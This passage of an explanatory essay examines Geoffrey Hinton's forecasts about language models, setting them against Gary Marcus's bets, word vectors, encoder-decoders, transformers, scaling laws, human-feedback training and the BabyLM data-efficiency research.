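Some sceptics argue from principle, as Yann LeCun has done about the limits of learning from text. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has also named tasks he thought machines would find hard. In a *New Yorker* article in June 2014, he proposed replacing the Turing test with one in which a program would watch any television programme or YouTube video and answer questions about it. Marcus made this proposal five months before Hinton's YouTube forecast, but set no deadline.

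Elon Musk had said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, would probably exist by 2029. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a bet on whether AI could manage at least three of five tasks. Two were about language: following the characters, conflicts and motives in a film, and reliably answering questions about a novel that went beyond the literal text. Marcus first offered $100,000, and other backers raised the stake to $500,000. Musk had not replied when the article appeared.

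Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated December 2024, lists ten tasks they agreed on. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, according to judges both men accept. In the film and novel tasks, the work must be new and the system may not read reviews. The film task also requires it to recognise when to laugh and to summarise the plot without spoilers or inventions.

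| Task | Where Marcus set it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a film | 2014 (any video), 2022, 2024 | Largely met for plot; less clear for humour and reliability |
| Answer questions about a novel | 2022, 2024 | Largely met for plot; "reliably" is still open to argument |
| Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | 2022 | Probably the furthest off, because it needs a capable robot |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 2022, 2024 | AI can write programs this long, but "bug-free" is much stricter |
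| Put published proofs into a form that a computer can check | 2022, 2024 | Close; the later bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20 |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventions | 2024 | Fluent enough; accuracy undecided |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | 2024 | Fluent enough; accuracy undecided |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | 2024 | Undecided |
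| Write Pulitzer-level books | 2024 | No generally accepted example |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | 2024 | No generally accepted example |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries | 2024 | Mathematical results are the best candidates |

These judgements are provisional because no panel has ruled on any of the tasks. The film entry is based partly on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could already follow a silent film in 2024. For the proofs, AI systems settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions in 2026, and proof-checking programs verified the results. Converting any paper a judge picks is a different task, but it no longer looks far off.

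Forecasters now mostly disagree with Marcus about the two language tasks from 2022. In Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, 402 forecasters put the chance of success before 2030 at 99%, and the site showed the same figure for films. But in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters give Marcus an 83% chance of winning the later bet.

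The terms explain much of the difference. Three of the ten tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so Brundage would lose even if AI managed the other seven. He also gave generous odds, promising $20,000 to charity if he loses, against $2,000 from Marcus. As an ordinary gamble, that would make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. If Marcus wins because no machine has written a prize-worthy screenplay, that will be very little evidence about whether machines can follow a story.

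### What separated good forecasts from bad ones

The 2016 translation milestone can be checked because it specified the comparison group, the kinds of text and the kinds of language. Dostert's "important functional areas" could have meant weather reports or everything a government reads. A forecast about a definite task can still be wrong. Alan Turing's 1950 prediction about machines that could pass for people, and Ray Kurzweil's later bet with Mitch Kapor on the same theme, are useful mainly because it is possible to show that the forecaster was wrong.

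Whether a forecast was right depended more on the choice of trend. Dostert extrapolated from sentences that his own team had picked, so his results measured how well the team could prepare a demonstration. By 2016, researchers had years of scores on shared tests, and Grace and colleagues noted that such trends had often been quite regular. They also cited a long-term study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation, which is a reason to trust trends more than expert judgment.

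Sceptics can go wrong by treating a list of current failures as a trend. In 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus pointed to the "bizarre and unexpected errors" that AI systems made. The errors were real, but forecasting what machines would do by 2029 also required knowing how fast the errors were disappearing.

The researchers gave each milestone a 50% chance of arriving by its forecast date, so even with perfect judgment, about half would have arrived early and half late. One early result in essay writing and one on-time result in translation therefore tell us little about their skill. A fairer check would cover all 20 milestones, out of 32, that they expected within ten years of 2016.

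Hinton's translation forecast meets these standards better than his forecast about common sense, because it was about a definite task and was based on results that encoder-decoders were already producing.

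## Why did Hinton expect networks trained on text to capture meaning?

Hinton was optimistic because he thought a neural network could learn to represent meaning as a list of numbers, without anyone telling it what words mean. By 2014 researchers had shown something like this for single words, and encoder-decoder networks were starting to do it for sentences. Hinton and his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later argued more broadly that predicting text very well requires understanding it.

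### Word vectors and the Paris-Rome sum

To a computer, "France" and "Italy" start out as two different labels, no more alike than "France" and "spoon". A word vector replaces the label with a list of numbers, and these lists can be more or less similar. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described a fast way to learn such vectors from huge amounts of text. One of the networks it described takes a word from a text and is trained to predict the words around it.

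Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give the probability that a word c appears near a word w as

P(c | w) = exp(s(c, w)) / Σ exp(s(k, w))

Here s(c, w) is a score, computed by multiplying the two words' vectors number by number and adding up the products. Each word has one vector for its role as w and another for its role as a neighbour. The sum Σ runs over every word k in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. Whenever c appears near w, training changes both vectors slightly to raise their score. "France" and "Italy" both appear near words such as "border", "president" and "wine", so training on these shared neighbours moves their vectors in the same direction.

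The vectors also turned out to support a kind of arithmetic. Real ones have hundreds of numbers, but two invented numbers per word are enough to show how it works:

- Paris = (9, 6)
- France = (9, 4)
- Italy = (2, 4)
- Rome = (2, 6)

If a network represents Paris as (9, 6), France as (9, 4) and Italy as (2, 4), then Paris − France + Italy = (2, 6), which is Rome. Subtracting France from Paris leaves (0, 2), the step from a country to its capital, and adding that step to Italy gives Rome. The network learned this step without being told what a capital was. Hinton used this example in The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015) and called it "quite remarkable".

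In practice, the sum never matches a word's position exactly, so the program looks for the closest word. Suppose training had put Rome at (4, 7) instead. The result, (2, 6), would be about 2.2 units from Rome and 2 from Italy, so Italy would be closest. The program answers "Rome" only because it excludes words that appear in the question. Mikolov and colleagues mentioned this rule in a parenthesis, and popular accounts usually left it out.

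The rule makes a big difference. Linzen (2016) lifted it in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* and found that the closest word was the third word of the question (Italy, in this example) 93% of the time. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) found that lifting it reduced accuracy on the standard set of analogies from 74% to 21%. Without the rule, the answer to "man is to king as woman is to what?" is "king".

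Linzen acknowledges that a person would not answer "Italy" either, so the rule is reasonable. But with the rule in place, a right answer may show only that the vector for "Rome" is near the vector for "Italy". Linzen tested this by ignoring the first two words and taking the nearest neighbour of the third. This got 70% of plurals right, because "bananas" is close to "banana" anyway. Over all categories it scored about 24%, against 60% for the full sum, so the arithmetic contributes something. The arithmetic also worked much better from capital to country (90% on well-known capitals) than from country to capital (53%), the direction of Hinton's example.

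### The family-tree network of 1986

The idea of learning such vectors goes back to Hinton's early work. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented back-propagation, the usual way of tracing a network's errors back to its weights. They said its ability to create useful new features set it apart from earlier, simpler methods.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same structure. He wrote the facts as triples, such as "Victoria, has-husband, James". The network received the first two items and had to produce the third. Each person had a separate input neuron, so nothing in the input indicated that any two people were alike. The network had to convert each person into a pattern of activity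 that it had learned before it could work out the answer.

Once the network was trained, Hinton could see features in these patterns, including a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family. A network can use such features to make sensible guesses. Suppose it has learned that old people have old husbands. If it then learns enough about a new person, Jane, to give her the pattern of an old person, it will favour old candidates for her husband, even if it has seen no facts about him.

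The experiment also combined the view that a concept is a bundle of features with the view that it consists of its relations to other concepts. Hinton's network received only relations, turned them into features, and used the features to infer further relations. This helps explain why he thought text might be enough to learn meaning from, since text mostly shows how words relate to other words.

The network learned about only two families of twelve people each, however, and it generalised badly when many of the facts were missing from its training. In 1986 Hinton also avoided claiming that it understood anything. He suggested describing a neuron by the set of people who activate it, to get around "awkward questions about whether the network really understands what old means".

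### The encoder-decoder, step by step

Word vectors alone cannot give the meaning of a sentence, because adding them loses word order. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) gives the example "Scientist killed by raging virus", which contains the same words as "Virus killed by raging scientist". Adding vectors also fails for names such as "Air Canada", because the meanings of "Air" and "Canada" do not combine to mean an airline.

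In his Reddit session of November 2014, Hinton explained how an encoder-decoder deals with a whole sentence. To translate from English to French:

1. The encoder reads the English words one at a time. After each word, it combines that word with its current state, a long list of numbers, to get a new state.
2. The state after the last word stands for the "thought" that the sentence expresses.
3. The decoder starts from this state and gives every French word a probability of coming first.
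4. As with any language model, the program picks a word and feeds it back in to get the next one.
5. This continues until the program picks a full stop.

If v is the final state of the encoder, x₁ to xₘ are the English words and y₁ to yₙ are the French ones, the probability of the French sentence is

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₘ) = P(y₁ | v) × P(y₂ | v, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | v, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is the formula for a language model with v added to every step. For "The cat sleeps." the correct translation is "Le chat dort." Half-way through training, the probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

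| What the decoder has to go on | Correct next word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| v | Le | 0.5 |
| v, "Le" | chat | 0.8 |
| v, "Le chat" | dort | 0.5 |
| v, "Le chat dort" | full stop | 0.9 |

The whole translation has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. The goal of training is to raise this probability for millions of sentences that people have already translated. The computer works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (here about −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −1.71), so each word adds a separate term. Back-propagation then shifts the weights a little. If this raises the probability of "dort" from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of the whole translation rises from 0.18 to 0.216.

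Training changes the encoder as well as the decoder. If "mange" (eats) had too high a probability, the reason may be that v did not record clearly enough what the cat was doing. Nobody specifies what v should look like. Hinton hoped to train one encoder and one decoder for each language, in every combination, so that v would not depend on any particular language. With 25 translations of the same Dutch sentence, he said, the Dutch encoder would get "25-way stereo on the thought".

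### The English-French result

A 2014 result from Google had raised Hinton's hopes. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le trained an encoder-decoder on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. They used a recurrent network called long short-term memory (LSTM), which is good at keeping information over many steps, and represented each English sentence as a vector v of 8,000 numbers. They also fed in the English sentences backwards, which put the first English words close to the first French ones and made it easier for the network to learn how they were connected.

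The networks' main competitor in translation was a phrase-based system, which collects translations of short phrases from existing texts and joins them together. Researchers compared the systems using BLEU, a score out of 100 based on how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One encoder-decoder | 30.59 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.30 |
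| Five encoder-decoders combined | 34.81 |
| Phrase-based baseline, with five encoder-decoders helping to choose among its candidate translations | 36.5 |
| Best published system | 37.0 |

The win was narrow, since it took five networks to beat the baseline, and even they did not match the best system of the time. But Hinton said the neural system had taken less than a person-year to develop, not counting Google's infrastructure. The situation reminded him of 2009, when neural networks had matched the established method in speech recognition, and he concluded that phrase-based translation was becoming obsolete.

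Hinton wasn't a neutral judge. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) describes him as a part-time research scientist at Google, and Sutskever and colleagues thank him for his comments. His forecast for translation was still a reasonable reading of the numbers, but their implications for meaning were much less clear.

### From good translation to meaning

Sutskever and colleagues reasoned that a translation is more or less a paraphrase, so training a network to translate should push it to produce vectors that capture what sentences mean. The network's design gives this argument some support, because the decoder never receives the English words, and anything in the French sentence that it could not have predicted without them must have come through the vector v.

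That shows that v contains what the decoder needed, which may be less than the meaning. "She saw the man with the telescope" is just as ambiguous in French, so a translator does not have to decide who has the telescope. But French has two words for "you", and choosing between them requires working out how well the speakers know each other. BLEU doesn't help much in judging whether a network gets this right, because it counts matching words, so a translation that drops the word for "not" may lose only a few points.

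Sutskever and colleagues also plotted the vectors for a handful of sentences on a two-dimensional chart. "Mary admires John" was close to "Mary is in love with John" and far from sentences with the two names swapped. Changing a sentence from active to passive moved its vector only a little. The encoder had evidently kept track of who did what to whom, which a sum of word vectors cannot do. But it also placed "admires" close to "is in love with", which means something different, and a few hand-picked sentences are weak evidence about the rest of the language.

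The sample translations were uneven too. In one, mobile phones are "vraiment une question" (really a question), where the human translator called them a problem. The network seems to have translated the wrong sense of "issue".

### Can one vector hold any sentence?

A sentence can have one word or a hundred, but v always has the same size. Neubig (2017) raises this objection to the basic encoder-decoder in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, and there was already evidence for the objection in 2014.

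In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) found that their encoder-decoder scored 20.99 BLEU on sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.92 on sentences of all lengths. A phrase-based system scored 32.00 and 33.30, so the drop was not just because longer sentences are harder to translate. One long sentence was about balancing "adequate access" to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools. The network turned it into a fluent French sentence about the rights of the child and a blood-collection business, losing most of the content.

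Cho and colleagues suspected that the vector lacked capacity. However, they had trained the network only on sentences of up to 30 words, so the long ones were also unfamiliar. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) likewise reports that the problem was worst for sentences longer than those in training, and that cutting them into short clauses improved the results. A chart in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* shows no decline up to 35 words and only a slight one for the longest sentences. That network was larger, and it read its sentences backwards.

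Simple arithmetic also suggests that v had enough capacity for almost any sentence people write. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 160,000 takes about 17 yes-or-no choices, so even if each of the 8,000 numbers in v stored only one such choice, v could hold a list of more than 450 words. People rarely write sentences that long, though no vector of fixed size can hold every possible sentence, because sentences have no maximum length. The main difficulty is learning to encode a sentence in the vector and decode it again.

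*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) introduced attention, which lets the decoder use information from each word of the source instead of one list of numbers for the whole sentence. This improved translations of every length, especially long ones. Researchers were therefore already moving away from the thought vector, in this strict sense of a single list, when Hinton promoted it to the public.

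In his slides of 2017, Hinton described a thought as a big pattern of neural activity, nothing like a string of symbols. He said in On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that words are just pointers to these patterns. For Hinton, thinking consists of the patterns interacting. He used this view to get from translation to common sense. The Guardian reported that he saw a plausible path from the software of 2015 to something approaching human reasoning and logic, and quoted him: "Basically, they'll have common sense." This was an expectation about later networks, since translation scores had not measured reasoning.

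### The argument from prediction

Sutskever later made a better argument, which does not depend on translations or a single vector. According to the transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that a network trained to predict the next word accurately in many different texts learns "a world model". He was speaking with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in a conversation that NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates to the day after GPT-4 launched.

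His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and says "the culprit is", and the next word is a name. If there are six suspects, a model that has learned only grammar can do no better than give each a probability of about 1 in 6, and to do much better it has to use the clues.

Hinton made a similar argument on *60 Minutes* in 2023, in reply to people who dismissed chatbots as mere autocomplete. He said a system has to understand the preceding sentences to predict the next word. This argument is stronger than the one from translation, because a translator can convey the clues in a detective story without solving the crime, but someone who has to name the murderer must solve it.

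A model could not, in general, predict text by memory alone. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if only one in a billion billion made sense, there would be far too many to store in a table. A model that predicts new text well must have learned regularities that carry over from the text it has seen.

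Hinton gave On the Media an example from ChatGPT. When asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it wrote that all socks are endowed with certain inalienable rights by their manufacturer. Hinton took this as a sign of understanding, because the manufacturer is to socks what God is to people. This is the same kind of analogy as Paris and Rome, except that no rule stopped the model from repeating "Creator". But "manufacturer" is also a common word in texts about products, so this one example is weak evidence.

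The argument establishes that if a model reliably names the culprit in new novels, where the name depends on the clues, it must be using information from the clues. It does not establish that any particular model can do this, or that a model which gets the name right has reasoned like a detective. The model may have learned that the murderer is seldom the first suspect, so a fair test needs new novels that also break the usual conventions.

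Training may also put little pressure on a model to solve the crime. It raises the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each word in the text. Raising the probability of the culprit's name from 1/6 to 0.9 improves the logarithm for that word by about 1.7, but in a novel of 100,000 words that raises the average by only 0.000017. Better grammar improves the prediction of nearly every word. A model could therefore become very good on average while remaining poor at identifying culprits. Sutskever's case is stronger if understanding motives and events also helps the model predict thousands of earlier words, as it probably does in a well-made plot.

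Finally, even a perfect predictor would have to write that the earth is flat in order to continue a flat-earth pamphlet.

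## Which later advances did the prediction depend on?

Hinton based his forecasts of 2014 and 2015 on encoder-decoders that turned each sentence into one list of numbers, which he called a thought vector. In *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015), Vinyals and Le at Google trained the same kind of network to converse, using film subtitles. Many replies sounded natural, but when asked where it lived, the network answered Los Angeles, then Madrid when the question changed slightly. The chatbots that later held real conversations had a different design and far more weights, were trained on far more text, and went through a further stage of training.

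### From attention to the transformer

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to the encoder-decoder in September 2014, two months before Hinton's Reddit session. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for every source word, h₁ to hₘ. Before the decoder writes word i, a small network gives each source word j a score eᵢⱼ for its relevance at that point. The decoder turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the lists in those proportions:

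aᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ hⱼ

Suppose the decoder is translating "The cat sleeps", has written "Le chat" and needs the next word. With invented scores, the sum works out like this:

| English word | Score | exp(score) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| cat | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| sleeps | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |

Two thirds of the mixture comes from "sleeps", which supplies the verb. The part from "cat" also helps, because a singular subject needs "dort" and a plural one "dorment". One step earlier, when the decoder was choosing "chat", most of the mixture would have come from "cat". Training adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model, without anyone labelling which words correspond.

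The encoder still had to read the words one after another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google removed that step in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. In a transformer, the words of a text attend to each other. The network computes three lists for each word: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of word j for word i is

eᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add step that scores pairs of word vectors, and d is the length of the lists. The shares follow as before, and the network uses them to mix the values. If "bank" appears near "river", the new list for "bank" can take in something from "river", so it no longer resembles the "bank" that lends money. A large model repeats this in dozens of layers. A language model lets each word draw only on earlier words, since the later ones are what it has to predict.

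A recurrent network cannot process word 100 until it has finished word 99. In training, a transformer can process every word of a passage at once, which suits graphics chips. One transformer, trained for three and a half days on eight chips, scored 41.8 BLEU on the English-French translation test. Five of the 2014 encoder-decoders together had scored 34.81 on the same test.

Hinton later played down the importance of transformers. He told Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history, that back-propagation had been the right method since the 1980s and that the main things missing were data and computing power. Transformers, he said, "had to be invented to make it really efficient". That probably understates their importance. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that recurrent networks predicted words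 near the start of a passage about as well as transformers did, but predicted later words less well. This matters because conversations and stories depend heavily on what came much earlier.

### Scale and the comparison with the brain

Hinton often compared the size of networks with that of the brain, treating a synapse (a connection between nerve cells) as the equivalent of a weight. His estimate of the number of synapses in the brain varied. He gave about 100 trillion in his Reddit session, a thousand trillion when he spoke to Robinson in 2016, and 100 trillion again in 2020.

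Hinton also told Robinson that it was hard to train a network with more than about a billion weights, roughly the number in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. He expected networks to reach a trillion within five years, about the number in a cubic centimetre. Google met that deadline in January 2021 with the Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion weights. It was a mixture of experts, a design Hinton had helped to invent in 1991. The network sent each token to one of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, so it used only a small fraction of its weights on any one token. The largest networks of 2021 that used every weight on every token had only about half a trillion. The forecast was still right, because Hinton had spoken only of how many weights people could train.

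In 2020 he told MIT Technology Review that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, was "a thousand times smaller than the brain". By his figure of 100 trillion synapses, it was about 570 times smaller, and by his 2016 figure, about 5,700 times smaller. The comparison is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and nobody knows how many weights are equivalent to one synapse.

It was also a poor guide to when machines would converse. In 2024 Meta released a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, fewer than half as many as GPT-3, but it conversed much better. Hinton had allowed for something like this in 2016, when he said that a trillion weights might be enough to exceed the brain if the artificial learning rule was better than the brain's.

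Scaling laws were a better guide. They describe how a model's loss, or prediction error, falls as the model grows. The loss is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough text and training, the loss of a model with N weights was proportional to N^−0.076. Ten times as many weights therefore multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. A loss of 3.0 would fall to about 2.5, raising the typical probability of the right token from 5% to 8%.

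Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a bigger budget should go mostly into bigger networks. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 networks and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the loss and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. The second term shrinks with more weights, and the third with more text. DeepMind had two networks that took similar amounts of computing to train:

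| Network | Weights | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.936 |

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on most of the language tests DeepMind ran. Gopher was four times bigger but had been trained on too little text for its size. The best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per weight, so GPT-3 should have been trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Hinton's comparisons with the brain counted only weights, although he answered "Both" when MIT Technology Review asked whether he meant bigger networks or more data.

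The laws, however, forecast prediction error, not conversational ability or common sense. A steady fall in loss made it reasonable to expect better models, but did not show what a model with a loss of 1.9 could do.

### Human ratings and checkable answers

A good text predictor can be an awkward conversational partner. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because lists of quiz questions are common in its training text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI dealt with this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Starting from GPT-3, they:

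1. had people write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained the model on them;
2. had people rank several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings;
3. let the language model write new answers, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

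If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

so a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance. Training the reward model consists of adjusting its weights until these probabilities match people's choices.

People preferred the answers of a post-trained version of GPT-3 with only 1.3 billion weights to those of the original, which was more than a hundred times bigger. Hinton told Mitchell that one might have expected to need 100 million examples, but that a fraction of a million already made a big difference. He credited OpenAI with realising this before Google did. The 33,000 rankings used in post-training are too few to learn English from, which suggests that post-training mostly brought out what the network had already learned from next-word prediction.

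Human ratings are less useful for teaching a model to reason, since a rater may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result instead. The model writes many solutions to each problem, a program compares the final answers with the known one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the successful solutions. OpenAI released o1, a model trained in this general way, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of its models raised its score on a hard American school mathematics contest from 16% to 71% without any human-written solutions to imitate at this stage. During training, its solutions grew longer and it rechecked its steps more often.

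Researchers disagree about whether training on checkable answers gave models new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the original models, without this training, solved at least as many problems. On that evidence, the training mostly made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find with enough attempts. This conclusion is hard to extend to the systems of late 2026, which have had far more training of this kind and have settled mathematical questions that were open for decades. The dispute also matters little for Hinton's forecast of real reasoning, because anyone who needs hundreds of guesses to solve a problem is not reasoning well.

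### What can a model learn from a child's share of language?

All this took an enormous amount of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates that a child receives between 100,000 and a million words of input a month, or at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) estimates the total at about 350 million words by college age. Llama 3 was therefore trained on roughly 30,000 times as much language as a college-age person has received.

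A computer can get through that much because many copies of one network can work at the same time. Hinton explained to Mitchell that the copies can each process different text and then pool the changes to their weights. He estimated that copies of a network with a trillion weights share about a trillion bits each time they do this, while a person conveys perhaps a hundred bits in a sentence.

The brain seems to have far more synapses than training examples, whereas Chinchilla had 20 examples for every weight. In an interview with AIhub, Hinton counted each fixation of the eyes as one training example, which makes about 10 billion in a lifetime. With 100 trillion synapses, the brain would have 10,000 synapses for every example.

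Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to close this gap. Its two standard tracks limit the training text to 100 million words or 10 million (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The 2026 edition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the first edition beat Llama 2, a much larger model trained on an ordinary amount of text, on the organisers' evaluation.

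Language models need surprisingly little text to learn grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) review these experiments in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* and report that the best model trained on 100 million words scored 86% on BLiMP, the test of paired sentences, level with the child-scale model that Mahowald and colleagues cited. The human baseline of 89% is for individuals, and the combined judgment of 20 people scored 96%. An ordinary GPT-2 network trained on the same amount of text scored 75%. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports 74% for a network of similar size trained on about 300 billion tokens. The two tests may have differed in detail, and BabyLM models usually go over their text several times, but the extra text seems to have helped very little with grammar.

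Bazin and colleagues found that small models barely beat chance on grammatically harder questions, such as the one formed from "The boy who is smiling is happy," and that increasing the training text from 10 to 50 million words did not help. To form this question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who picked up the rule "move the first 'is'" would produce "Is the boy who smiling is happy?"

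Other abilities suffer more from a shortage of text. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) say that models trained on this little text do not reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanisms appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. They also describe an experiment in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks an unspoken rule of conversation, such as staying relevant.

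The 10-million-word track of 2026 shows the same pattern. Its GPT-2 baseline scored 65% on BLiMP, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of the leading entries in September and found BLiMP scores of 67% to 73%. On a test of everyday physical sense, the same entries scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%. A model can apparently learn most English agreement rules from 10 million words without learning everyday physical facts, such as which household objects can hold soup.

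### Does the data gap count against the forecast?

Hinton predicted what machines would be able to do, so a machine that can hold a conversation counts in favor of his forecast even if it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The need for so much text would count against the forecast only where too little text exists, as in languages that people seldom write down.

It is a more serious problem for anyone who treats these models as theories of how children learn. Speech addressed to children ought to suit a child-like learner, but Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from it. GPT-2 networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better on BLiMP than networks trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Children also get better at learning words over time, but *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* found no such acceleration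 in models, even those trained on speech to children.

There is some evidence that language models and children learn words in similar ways. *Baby Scale* (2026) used transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months, and found that the probabilities its models gave to words were correlated with how well children learned those words. The correlation may come from the speech itself rather than a shared way of learning, since frequent words in clear contexts are easy for any learner.

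The comparison of word counts is also unfair to the models in one respect. A child hears "cup" while someone holds one out, and can ask for it and see what happens, whereas a model gets only the word. But adding pictures hasn't yet closed the gap. Charpentier and colleagues report that no entry in 2024 beat the organisers' baselines for models with images, and that only one such model was entered in 2025. They suspect that the format in which they supplied the images held entrants back.

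Linguists care about the result because of Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument that children hear too little language to learn grammar without some inborn knowledge of it. Some researchers have said that language models refute this. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because models trained on about as much language as a child hears do not yet learn the constructions the argument is about. They add that this failure doesn't prove Chomsky right, since a better learner without inborn grammar might later succeed.

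### What Hinton saw coming

Hinton was clearest about scale. He told Robinson in 2016 that faster computers and bigger data sets would certainly sustain progress, and his trillion-weight forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong. He also described attention in January 2017, when his list of recent improvements in *Four Questions For* included methods that help a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. He did not say that attention could replace recurrent networks altogether, which Vaswani and colleagues showed five months later.

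In the same interview, Hinton suggested that understanding documents might require new types of temporary memory. A transformer has one, in a sense, because it keeps lists of numbers for all the earlier words and can refer back to any of them. Hinton was working on a different approach, which the transformer did not use. He wanted connections that change on several timescales, so that a network could store recent events in fast-changing weights. O'Reilly's *Geoff Hinton* reports that he first had the idea in 1973 and published a major paper on it in 2016.

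By 2020 he was calling for more breakthroughs, particularly in getting big vectors (lists of numbers) "to implement things like reason", but he could not say what they would be. The best candidate so far is training models on problems whose answers can be checked. This does not fit neatly with his view of thought. He told MIT Technology Review that symbols exist only in the outside world and that the mind operates on vectors, but reasoning models improved largely by writing out their intermediate steps in words.

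Some of what he expected proved unnecessary. In the Reddit session he called the usual plain layers of artificial neurons "utterly crazy" as a model of the brain's cortex, and hoped to replace them with "capsules", structured groups of neurons that detect agreement between detailed predictions. Language models still use plain layers, but much larger ones. In 2016 he was most excited about "radically new types of neural network", and in 2017 he suspected that progress might require radical changes in the neurons themselves. But he wanted new neurons so that networks could learn from small amounts of data, and the companies that built the chatbots never solved that problem and used more text instead.

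## Can a system trained only on text grasp meaning?

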